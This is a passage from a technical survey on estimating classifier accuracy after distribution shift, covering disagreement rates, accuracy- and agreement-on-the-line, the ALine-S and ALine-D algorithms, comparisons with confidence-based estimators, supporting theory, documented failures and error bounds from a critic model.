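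The most recent account, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026), focuses on label noise. Disagreement equals error exactly if a learner's predictions, over many training runs, are distributed like fresh labels for the same input. This is close to what Nakkiran and Bansal saw with the mislabelled cats. The equality fails for learners that average the noise away. Nikolaou compared two learners on a two-class task where random label flips prevent any classifier from getting below 15% error. The first predicts the label of the nearest training example. Two such classifiers trained on separate samples disagreed on 30% of inputs, and the learner's error rate was 27%. The second was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Two forests disagreed on only 1.4% of inputs, but their error rate was 15.4%.

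The forests' disagreement roughly reflects their error above the unavoidable 15%. The same problem affects ensembles of neural networks. In the example with 80% of votes for A, two very large ensembles would both answer A every time, so they would never disagree, but each would be wrong on 20% of the inputs.

Nikolaou also points out that runs on the same data reveal only the variation from the seed. The nearest-neighbour rule has no seed, so two copies trained on the same data never disagree, however noisy the labels. Models trained on different cross-validation folds have a milder version of this problem, because with more than two folds they share most of their training examples, including the mislabelled ones. Training on separate halves of the data avoids this, but it does not help if the labels are wrong more often in one direction than the other, because every model then learns the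 same shifted boundary.

Methods that make training runs more consistent can also weaken the equality between disagreement and error. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* proves that if a training method is class-wise calibrated, its runs must vary in their scores on a finite test set. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports that averaging each network's predictions over several altered copies of an image reduced the variation between runs but made calibration worse.

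### Using the estimate in practice

A developer with unshifted data should first consider labelling a random sample of it. With 500 labels and an error rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 points either way. The uncertainty is comparable when estimating error from disagreement, where a 10% disagreement rate between re-seeded image classifiers suggests an error rate of 10% to 13%, but the estimate from labels doesn't depend on calibration.

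Disagreement is more useful when labels are expensive and there are many training recipes to compare. It is best to use several pairs of single networks, not pairs of ensembles, and to check the ratio of error to disagreement on a small labelled sample for at least one recipe. For the BERT models on MNLI, this check would have given a ratio of about 2.3, showing that the raw disagreement rate greatly underestimated error. A ratio measured on ID data may not hold under a shift. For the pretrained PACS networks trained on photos, error was about 0.8 times disagreement on new photos and 2.9 times on sketches.

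## Estimating accuracy after a shift from lines of agreement

Even when the raw disagreement rate underestimates error, as it did on the PACS sketches, a developer can measure how far agreement between models falls from ID to OOD data. On many benchmarks, accuracy falls along nearly the same line, so the developer can use the drop in agreement to estimate OOD accuracy without OOD labels.

### Accuracy-on-the-line

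In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models on pairs of ID and OOD datasets and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For most pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The line was usually below the diagonal, so models lost accuracy after the shift, but by a predictable amount. Training a model for longer, giving it more data from the same source or changing its hyperparameters moved it along the line. Even logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the same line as deep networks.

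Converting both accuracies with the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, brings the points much closer to a line. The probit of a fraction p is the value below which a standard bell curve has a fraction p of its area. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% have probits of 0, 1 and 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 90% to 95% is almost three times as long as the step from 50% to 55%. Without the transform, a sloping line would eventually predict accuracies above 100% or below zero.

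The table gives the R² of the line (1 is a perfect fit) for some of the shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are new test sets whose creators tried to repeat how the original test sets were collected. In fMoW, models classify satellite images from later years than the training images, and in iWildCam, they classify wildlife photos from cameras in new places.

| Shift | Models | R² of ID and OOD accuracy |
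|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photos with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| fMoW | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which models must find tumours. Its out-of-distribution images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images.

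### Agreement-on-the-line

Fitting the accuracy line requires OOD labels. Baek and colleagues found a way round this in 2022. They plotted pairs of neural networks in the same way, with the pair's ID agreement rate on one axis and its OOD agreement rate on the other, and reported three properties:

1. When ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line, so do ID and OOD agreement.
2. The two lines then have nearly the same slope and intercept.
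3. When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either.

If a is the slope and b the intercept, the first two properties say that

**Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b**

**Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b**

The agreement line requires no labels, so a developer can fit it and use its slope and intercept for the accuracy line. If the agreement line fits poorly, the third property suggests that the accuracy line can't be trusted.

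These patterns come from experiments and have little theory behind them, and the accuracy and agreement lines match only approximately. For CIFAR-10 photos with added fog, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, while the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. The pattern also seems to be specific to neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers fit the accuracy line, but agreement between pairs of them does not have the same slope.

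Agreement-on-the-line is a weaker condition than GDE, which requires a pair's agreement rate to equal its accuracy. Most of the pairs Baek and colleagues examined did not satisfy GDE on either ID or OOD data, but they still lay on the line, including pairs with different architectures and pairs of checkpoints from one training run. If a pair satisfies GDE on ID data and the lines match, the pair should also satisfy it on OOD data.

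### ALine-S

Baek and colleagues turned the pattern into two algorithms. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Run every model on the ID test set and on the unlabelled OOD data.
2. For each pair of models, record the agreement rate on each set.
3. Convert these rates to probits and fit a line to them by least squares.
4. Take the probit of a model's ID accuracy, apply the line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

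Suppose a network is 95% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos and a developer wants to estimate its accuracy in fog. The probit of 95% is 1.645. The agreement line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239, or 1.192, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3%. The accuracy line, which the developer could not fit without labels, gives 0.834 × 1.645 − 0.228, or 1.144, which corresponds to 87.4%. The mismatch between the lines adds an error of about one point. For a network with 80% accuracy on ordinary photos, the two lines give 68.9% and 68.2%. The agreement line thus predicts a loss of about 11 points for this network, compared with 7 for the more accurate one.

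### ALine-D

ALine-S uses the agreement rates only to fit the line, so it gives the same estimate to any two models with the same ID accuracy. ALine-D also uses each pair's own agreement rate on the new data. For two models, let v₁ and v₂ be the probits of their ID accuracies and w₁ and w₂ the unknown probits of their OOD accuracies. Let r be the probit of their ID agreement and r′ that of their OOD agreement. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then (w₁ + w₂)/2 = a(v₁ + v₂)/2 + b and r′ = ar + b. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b:

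**(w₁ + w₂)/2 = r′ + a · [(v₁ + v₂)/2 − r]**

Every term on the right-hand side is known once the slope is fitted. The first term is the raw agreement rate on the new data, and the second corrects it for the gap between accuracy and agreement on ID data. For a pair that satisfies GDE on ID data, the correction is close to zero.

Each pair of models gives one such equation, and ALine-D finds the OOD accuracies that best fit all of them. Two models give one equation for two unknowns, which has many solutions. Three models give three equations for three unknowns, which have a single solution, and ten models give 45 equations for ten unknowns. ALine-S also needs at least three models, because two models form only one pair, which gives one point, and one point does not determine a line.

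An invented example shows how the algorithms can differ. Models A, B and C have ID accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85%. After a shift, the agreement rate of A and B falls from 91% to 82%, that of A and C from 87% to 78%, and that of B and C from 85% to 72%. The fitted line has a slope of 1.02 and an intercept of −0.43.

| Model | ID accuracy | ALine-S estimate | ALine-D estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
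| B | 90% | 80.8% | 77.6% |
| C | 85% | 73.3% | 74.5% |

Both pairs that include B agree less on the new data than the line predicts, while A and C agree more. ALine-D therefore lowers its accuracy estimate for B and raises its estimates for A and C. This is right if B has become less accurate than its in-distribution score suggests. But the agreement rates would look the same if A and C had both begun to make the same mistakes and B had not, and then the adjustment would be wrong.

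### Choosing the models and data

Both algorithms need labelled ID data to measure ID accuracy, unlabelled OOD data, and the predictions of at least three models. They don't need the models' weights or their confidence in each prediction. The same approach works for scores other than accuracy. In a test on questions about Amazon reviews, Baek and colleagues scored one model's answers against another's with F1, a measure of overlap between answers. ALine-D's estimates of the true F1 scores were off by an average of 2.8 points across 99 models.

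The models should differ in accuracy, unlike the near-equal models that suit most other uses of disagreement. With three copies of a network trained from different seeds, all three pairs would have nearly the same ID agreement. Their points would sit almost directly above one another, so lines with very different slopes would fit them about equally well. Adding some less accurate models spreads the points out.

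Checkpoints from one training run can provide this spread with little extra compute, because early and late checkpoints differ in accuracy. Baek and colleagues trained one ResNet18 for 150 epochs (passes through the data), saved it every five epochs, and used ALine-D to estimate each checkpoint's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. Pairs of checkpoints lay on the same agreement line as other pairs.

Adding models doesn't always improve the estimate. On CIFAR-10.1, the estimation error fell quickly as Baek and colleagues added models, but on foggy CIFAR-10 photos it was below 1.8 points from the start and did not improve. They concluded that fewer than 15 models can be enough when the linear relationship holds. Mixing architectures gave better estimates than using one architecture on both of these datasets, but worse ones on fMoW.

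The source of variation matters much more for models fine-tuned from a single foundation model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares variation from the starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training data, and the choice of a 10% subset of the data. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. SNLI contains sentence pairs like those in MNLI, and the Reddit test contains reading-comprehension questions.

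| What differs between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photos | SNLI | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer's starting weights | 14.6% | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 15.5% | 13.9% |

When only the data order or subset varied, the models still agreed nearly as often on OOD data as on ID data. The agreement line was then too close to the diagonal and implied too small a fall in accuracy. Networks trained from scratch for many epochs did not have this problem. A developer who fine-tunes a foundation model should therefore give the final layer new random weights in every run and train some runs longer than others so that their accuracies differ.

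### Comparison with confidence-based estimators

The main alternatives use a single model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. Average confidence (AC) estimates accuracy as the mean confidence on the OOD data, which is too high when the model is overconfident. Difference of confidences (DOC) takes the model's ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence from the ID to the OOD data, so overconfidence cancels out if it is the same on both.

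Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, estimates accuracy by counting the inputs that score below a threshold instead of averaging confidences. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 ID test inputs wrong, ATC sets the threshold so that 100 of the 1,000 score below it. If 220 of 1,000 new inputs score below it, the estimated accuracy is 78%. Some correct predictions fall below the threshold and some wrong ones above it. As Garg and colleagues explain, the threshold makes these two kinds of mistake equally common on ID data, so they cancel out. The estimate is accurate after a shift only if they still roughly cancel.

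In 2022, Baek and colleagues reported that ALine outperformed these methods, including on some shifts where accuracy did not follow a line. Kim, Sun, Baek and colleagues compared the same estimators on five groups of shifts in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), with less favourable results for ALine. The first three rows of the table cover photos with synthetic corruptions such as noise and blur. Each figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and actual accuracy. "Raw agreement" uses a pair's OOD agreement rate as the estimate.

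| OOD data | AC | DOC | ATC | Raw agreement | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 17.4 | 15.0 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 18.3 | 12.8 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 17.3 | 13.7 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 21.7 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| iWildCam | 23.9 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

ATC was the most accurate method on two groups of shifts, raw agreement on two and DOC on one. Neither version of ALine was the most accurate on any group, but ALine-D was more consistent. It was never more than 2.2 points behind the best method, while ATC was 4.4 points behind on iWildCam and raw agreement was 5.1 points behind on corrupted ImageNet. Someone who doesn't know in advance which method will suit a shift might reasonably prefer ALine-D. But on Camelyon17 even the best estimate was off by 12 points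 on average, which is too much to tell a usable tumour detector from a poor one.

The averages also hide large differences in error between shifts. On CIFAR-10 photos with added snow, ALine-D was off by only 0.9 points, but on photos with random noise, where the agreement line fits badly, the average error was about 11 points.

ALine estimated accuracy much better after test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network using the unlabelled new inputs. Kim and colleagues tried several adaptation methods on each group of shifts, and one of the two versions of ALine gave the best estimate in 16 of the 18 combinations. On Camelyon17, ALine-D's error fell to 1.4 points with one of these methods, compared with 3.1 for ATC. These estimates apply only to the adapted networks, so a developer who intends to deploy the original network cannot use them.

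### Newer estimators

Counting disagreements discards information. Two models that give the same class probabilities of 51% and 49% count as disagreeing, while two that give it 99% and 55% count as agreeing. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, replaced the count with measures of the distance between the models' full sets of predicted probabilities. The most successful was the Hellinger distance. If the two models assign probabilities pₖ and qₖ to class k, it is

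**H = √(½ Σₖ (√pₖ − √qₖ)²)**

With two classes, the distance is 0.01 for the first pair of models and 0.44 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Schirmer and colleagues used these distances in ALine-D with 19 image classifiers. Across the 22 mild corruptions for which every measure closely followed a line, the Hellinger distance gave the smallest percentage error on 17. For light fog on CIFAR-10 photos, its error was 0.7%, compared with 2.3% for ordinary disagreement. Across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, ordinary disagreement did better, with a median error of 8.1% against 10.2%. They define a model's error under each measure as the distance between its prediction and the correct label, so the Hellinger figures are for estimates of a score that takes confidence into account, while ordinary disagreement estimates the share of wrong answers.

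*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the widest comparison so far, applied ten estimators to 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. It tested how well the estimators rank models, not how close their estimates are. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between estimated and true performance, which is 1 if the estimates put the models in the right order and −1 if they reverse it. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7. Agreement-on-the-line was effective on 20 datasets, more than any other method. ATC was effective on 19, and COTT, which compares the predicted classes on new data with the mix of classes in the ID data, on 18.

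The correlation for agreement was −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on a test of chest X-rays from ill women, so choosing the model with the highest estimate would tend to pick a bad one. ATC's correlations on these datasets were 0.30 and 0.05, which are also too low to be of much use. A high rank correlation is enough for choosing among models, but not for deciding whether the chosen one is accurate enough to use, because an estimator that is 20 points too high for every model still ranks them perfectly.

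Yu and colleagues also found evidence that the line does not depend on calibration the way GDE does. Models were much worse calibrated on RxRx1, a set of cell images from new laboratory batches, than on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. But agreement ranked the models better on RxRx1, with a correlation of 0.98, than on ImageNet-R, where it was 0.93.

Some newer estimators have no published comparison with ALine on the same models. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) use labelled ID data to learn which regions of a network's raw output scores tend to go with correct predictions. On CIFAR-10.2, another repeat of the CIFAR-10 test set, one version of their method was off by 0.6 points and ATC by 4.6. On ImageNet-V2, the best version of ALSA was off by 3.2 points and ATC by 0.8. They discuss agreement-on-the-line but did not test it.

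Other work improves the confidence-based methods by treating each class separately. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test on heart images from only the two rarest classes. In this test, class-specific confidence scores reduced DOC's average error from 14.4 to 5.1 points but hardly changed ATC's error, which was already 3.2 points.

Changes in class frequency remain a problem for several of these methods. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares ways to choose a pretrained network for classifying white blood cells when the images come from new equipment. One selector, a simplified form of ALine, multiplied each network's ID accuracy by the ratio of its OOD agreement with the other networks to its ID agreement with them. With balanced classes, its ranking correlated at 0.88 with the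 true ranking, compared with 0.27 for ID accuracy alone. A measure of how evenly a single network's predictions were spread over the classes did about as well, at 0.89, without needing other networks, but it failed consistently when some cell types became more common than others. The paper did not test the agreement-based selector under those conditions, which are common in clinics.

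## Checking when the lines of agreement can be trusted

ALine works only if the agreement line matches the accuracy line. If the agreement line fits poorly, the two lines may not match. The table shows how well this check worked on four of the shifts that Baek and colleagues studied, all after the probit transform.

| Shift | R² of accuracy | R² of agreement | Slope of accuracy line | Slope of agreement line |
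|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to foggy photos | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.768 | 0.839 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

The check correctly rejects iWildCam and Camelyon17. CIFAR-10.2 passes easily, but the slopes of its agreement and accuracy lines differ by more than chance would explain. For a network with 95% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. A high R² shows that the agreement points lie close to a line, but not that the accuracy points lie close to the same line.

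Baek and colleagues called an R² of at least 0.95 strong and one of at most 0.75 weak, but they chose these cut-offs only to describe their eight main shifts. Accuracy estimates can have very large errors when the R² falls between them. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, the R² of agreement was 0.93 for CIFAR-100 photos blurred as if through glass, and ALine-D's average error was 66% of the true accuracy. On Camelyon17 the R² was only 0.59, but the error was 10%.

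The check also can't detect a change in the correct labels, since agreement doesn't depend on them. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, trained simple two-layer networks on Camelyon17 images from one hospital and tested them on images from another. Disagreement followed a line, but error showed no clear linear trend. They attribute this to a change in how labels depend on inputs. For the deeper networks in the table, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, so the check gave the right answer. Models that share a shortcut can also wrongly pass the check.

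### Why accuracy can follow a line

Miller and colleagues describe a simple case in which accuracy must follow a line. There are two equally common classes, and the inputs in each form a multidimensional bell curve, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. Both have the same covariance Σ, which describes how far the inputs spread in each direction. A linear classifier with weights θ picks a class from the sign of θ·x, where x is the input. Its accuracy is

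**Accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ))**

The probit of the accuracy is therefore the fraction inside the brackets. If a shift multiplies the centres by α and the standard deviation in every direction by γ, it multiplies this fraction by α/γ for every linear classifier, so all the classifiers lie on a line through the origin with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, accuracies of 97.7% and 84.1% fall to 91.9% and 75.8%.

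When the inputs spread equally in all directions, the centres can also move in a random direction with only a small departure from the line, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. But the direction must be independent of the classifiers. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that moves them off the line, and pretraining data that contain information about the shift can lift some models above it.

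The linear relationship can also fail if the shape of the data's covariance changes. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 photos. The linear fit for accuracy had an R² of 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the photos.

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) make an assumption about the models instead of the shape of the data, namely that two models agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply. They show that a linear trend in accuracy must then occur unless the shift is large. In the extreme case, a stronger model is right wherever a weaker one is. If that remains true after the shift, their accuracy ranking cannot reverse.

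The relation between ID and OOD performance need not be linear. *Monotonic Risk Relations under Distribution Shifts* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024) shows that for a large class of estimators, OOD performance changes monotonically with ID performance as settings such as the amount of training data vary. Different classes of estimators follow different curves, so a single line drawn through a mixture of them may fit none of them well.

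### Why agreement may not match accuracy

None of these results shows that agreement follows the same line. Lee and colleagues studied whether it does in regression, where models predict a number and disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' predictions. Their networks have a fixed, random first layer and a trained second layer. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs whose covariance shifts, a noisy linear target, and a large sample size, input dimension and network width.

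As the width varies, disagreement before and after the shift follows an exact line if the network has more random features than training examples and is trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). With regularisation the line is only approximate, and with fewer features than examples it disappears. The two networks must also have different random layers, since networks with the same random layer and different training data do not produce a line.

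When the disagreement line is exact, it has the same slope as the error line but can have a different intercept. If the intercepts differ, an estimate that uses the disagreement line's intercept would be wrong even if every point lay on that line. If only the intercept is wrong, a small labelled OOD sample could correct it.

In *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) return to classification and to Miller and colleagues' bell curves. Each of their models mixes the best possible linear classifier with a random direction, to imitate training that stops at different points. How often two models agree depends on their accuracies and on a similarity score, the cosine of the angle between their weights after adjusting for the covariance. Two models with a score of 1 always give the same answer.

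A shift that only rescales the data changes the accuracies but not the similarity. The table applies their formulas to two models whose accuracies both fall from 93.3% to 88.5%, which corresponds to a slope of 0.8. The last column gives the OOD agreement that would put the pair on the accuracy line.

| Similarity | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 79.6% | 82.2% |
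| 0.47 | 90.1% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| 0.9 | 95.4% | 93.1% | 91.2% |

Very similar models continue to agree after the shift, so a line fitted to them would make the loss of accuracy look too small. Very dissimilar models would make it look too large. Under Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter's approximation, agreement stays close to the accuracy line for this pair if the similarity is between about 0.15 and 0.79. The range narrows to 0.22–0.36 with a slope of 0.4, which means a much larger shift. Mania and Sra's argument for the accuracy line relies on models being similar, but if they are too similar, agreement no longer matches that line.

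Most pairs fall within the range only if the best possible classifier is highly accurate, the shift is not too large, and the data vary in many directions. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, similarity differs widely from pair to pair and the agreement points scatter.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter tested these conditions on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. They trained linear CIFAR-10 classifiers on its features and tested them under 19 kinds of corruption. On six of these, agreement followed a line less closely than accuracy did. With Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement, while with fog both were 0.99. The features of these six corrupted sets varied along fewer directions, as the theory predicts. The check rejects these shifts unnecessarily, because accuracy still roughly follows a line.

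They also proved a bound that limits the opposite mistake, in which agreement follows a line and accuracy doesn't. If one model's OOD accuracy falls below the line, its agreement with the best classifier must depart from the line too. For example, if the best classifier has 97.7% ID accuracy, the other model has 84.1%, and the slope is 0.8, the departure in agreement is at least 83% as large as the departure in accuracy. With a slope of 0.2, the guaranteed minimum falls to 27%.

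They describe this as ruling out false positives, which is too strong for practical use. The bound covers only one of the three terms that make up the departure in agreement, and the other two could offset it. The bound also assumes the set contains the best possible classifier, whose accuracy lies on the line by definition. A developer without OOD labels cannot tell whether any of their models is that good on the new data.

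### Fine-tuned foundation models

The theory fits the finding that copies fine-tuned from one foundation model agree too often on OOD data unless each copy starts with a new random final layer. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* also tested this on OfficeHome, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles. The researchers trained linear classifiers on CLIP's features for one style and estimated their accuracy on the other three. The table gives the average error of ALine-S as a percentage of the true accuracy.

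| Training style | Random final layers | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 14% | 21% | 121% |
| Clip art | 12% | 28% | 78% |
| Product photos | 14% | 110% | 93% |
| Everyday photos | 10% | 33% | 3,078% |

The choice mattered less when they fine-tuned whole language models. On reading-comprehension questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's error was 6% with random final layers, 10% with different data orders and 16% with different data subsets. Random final layers still left a large error when the researchers fine-tuned all of CLIP on CIFAR-10. The error averaged 29% across corruptions, compared with 70% for data order and 34% for data subsets.

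Models fine-tuned from different foundation models can also share a line. The researchers combined models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. All followed the same accuracy line on text classification and reading comprehension, and the agreement line matched it. On SNLI, ALine-D's error was 2.9%, compared with 6.3% for ATC, the confidence-based method. On four reading-comprehension shifts, ALine-D's errors ranged from 1.6% to 6.3%, and ATC's from 4.0% to 24.4%. The pattern also held for fine-tuned models that generate their answers, but the researchers did not study long-form text.

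There is less reason to trust the lines for image models. Earlier work found that image models pretrained on different data can lie on different accuracy lines, so the researchers used only CLIP for their image estimates. ALine-D's error was 2.0% on CIFAR-10.1, 8.4% on ImageNet-V2 and 14.3% on the fMoW satellite images. ATC's error on ImageNet-V2 was 3.0%.

All these results depend on fine-tuning. Checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B that had not been fine-tuned did not lie close to a line in either F1 score or agreement. A developer who only prompts a set of language models therefore cannot assume that ALine will work.

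### Documented breakdowns

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that neither averaging ten training runs of each network nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the wide spread in OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. On iWildCam, mixing kinds of models causes part of the problem. Pretrained networks follow a different line from networks trained from scratch, and the amount of weight decay (a form of regularisation) used in fine-tuning also affects the relation.

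When the check fails, the size of ALine-D's error is hard to predict. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, ALine-D was off by 5.5 points on Camelyon17, while Kim and colleagues measured 13.5 points with other networks. ATC is often a better fallback. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* lists 12 shifts for which the R² of agreement was below 0.95, and ATC beat ALine-D on 11 of them. On ImageNet photos with Gaussian noise, ATC's error was 13% and ALine-D's was 50%. But ATC also did badly on some shifts, with an error of 43% on CIFAR-10 photos with the same kind of noise.

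When Baek and colleagues tested logistic regression, kernel methods and boosted classifiers on foggy CIFAR-10 photos, the two lines didn't match, as with random forests and nearest neighbours. But later results for linear classifiers on CLIP's features show that the lines can match outside neural networks, and that whether they do depends on the features a model receives.

OOD accuracy can even fall as ID accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect by combining mislabelled training data with features irrelevant to the task. A model can't fit every wrong label using the relevant features, so to fit them all it has to give weight to irrelevant ones. This may do little harm on ID data, but a shift in the irrelevant features can change many of the model's answers.

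They tested this on more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, using a version of fMoW in which the region of the world was a clue to the label. They corrupted each label with 50% probability. Among networks that fitted the noisy training data perfectly, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when networks did not fit all the noisy labels. They saw a similar reversal on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label.

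In a simulation with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones, adding noisy examples raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, so more data did not solve the problem. This effect appeared when the direction of the shift strongly opposed the weights the classifier had given to irrelevant features, and disappeared as the two became perpendicular.

Sanyal and colleagues also cite work in which Teney and others found inverse relations between ID and OOD performance on real datasets. In these cases, the model with the best ID accuracy would be one of the worst on OOD data. Sanyal and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiments don't show whether ID and OOD agreement would also be inversely related. If they were, ALine could still give good estimates, but if agreement kept a positive slope, ALine would rank the models in the wrong order.

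### Restoring the line with test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation can bring accuracy and agreement back onto a line. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages and variances stored during training. The simplest method Kim and colleagues tried, BN_Adapt, recalculates these statistics from the new inputs. Another, TENT, also adjusts the layers to make the network's predictions more confident.

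On Camelyon17, TENT raised the R² of accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97 and that of agreement from 0.15 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 photos with Gaussian noise, both R² values rose from below 0.4 to 0.99 after BN_Adapt. TENT reduced ALine's average error on these photos from 10.8 to 2.3 points.

Kim and colleagues explain this with Miller and colleagues' bell-curve theory. They compared the features that reach a network's final layer on clean and noisy photos. BN_Adapt raised the cosine similarity between the two from 0.69 to 0.99 for the class averages and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances, so the shift became close to a simple change of scale. The theory predicts a slope of 0.751 after adaptation, and the measured slope was 0.758.

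Adapted networks can lie close to a line and still lose a lot of accuracy. This happened on ImageNet photos with another kind of noise, where they lost about 40 points. Adaptation also does not always improve the estimate. Averaged over all the ImageNet corruptions, ALine-D was off by 6.0 points before BN_Adapt and 6.1 after it.

The method must also change the features. With T3A, which adapts only the final classifier, the R² of agreement on noisy CIFAR-10 photos was just 0.46. Adaptation was less consistent for vision transformers, which use a different kind of normalisation. Developers need some ID data to compare agreement before and after the shift, but 5% of the original amount gave nearly the same results.

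### Checks before trusting an estimate

1. Plot agreement for models with a wide range of ID accuracies. Treat an R² below about 0.95, or a flat or negative slope, as a reason not to use ALine.
2. Fit separate lines for models with different architectures or pretraining. If the lines differ, don't pool the models.
3. When fine-tuning one foundation model, give every copy a new random final layer. An agreement line very close to the diagonal may mean that the copies are too similar.
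4. Find out whether the models have memorised noisy training labels. If they have, add some that stopped training earlier and see whether the line changes.
5. Compare the accuracy and agreement lines on a labelled shift that resembles the expected one. This can reveal a mismatch in slope or intercept that R² hides.
6. Compare the estimate with ATC's, and investigate if they are far apart.
7. Label a small random sample of the new data. At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a 95% confidence interval of about eight points either way, which is enough to expose the largest errors, including those caused by a change in how labels depend on inputs.

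## Bounding the error with a model trained to disagree

An estimate from the agreement line can be far too optimistic even when it passes the available checks. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model may prefer an upper bound, an error rate that the model is unlikely to exceed. Comparing ordinary models can't provide one, because they may all make the same mistakes. Rosenfeld and Garg train a second model, the critic, to disagree with the deployed model as often as possible on the new data while agreeing with it on ID data. If even the critic rarely disagrees on the new data, the shift has probably done little harm. If it disagrees often, the deployed model could be wrong on many of the new inputs, because a rule that fits the ID data labels them differently.

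If a second model's error rate e₂ is known, it gives an upper bound on the first model's error rate e₁. Whenever the first model is wrong, either the second is also wrong or the two disagree, so e₁ is at most e₂ + d, where d is the rate at which they disagree. If the second model errs on at most 8% of inputs and the two disagree on 3%, the first errs on at most 11%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds a model's error through its disagreement with a second model that has a proven error guarantee. Such guarantees cover data from the same source as the training data, so bounding the error after a shift requires another argument.

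### Deriving the bound

The disagreement discrepancy of two models, written Δ, is their disagreement rate on the new data minus their disagreement rate on ID data. The correct labelling can take the place of one of the models. A model's error rate is then its disagreement rate with the correct labelling, so it follows from the definition that

**OOD error = ID error + Δ(model, correct labelling)**

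Nobody can compute the last term without OOD labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the critic's discrepancy:

**OOD error ≤ ID error + Δ(model, critic)**

This holds if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labelling. That means the model's accuracy would fall by at least as much as it really does if the critic's answers were the correct ones.

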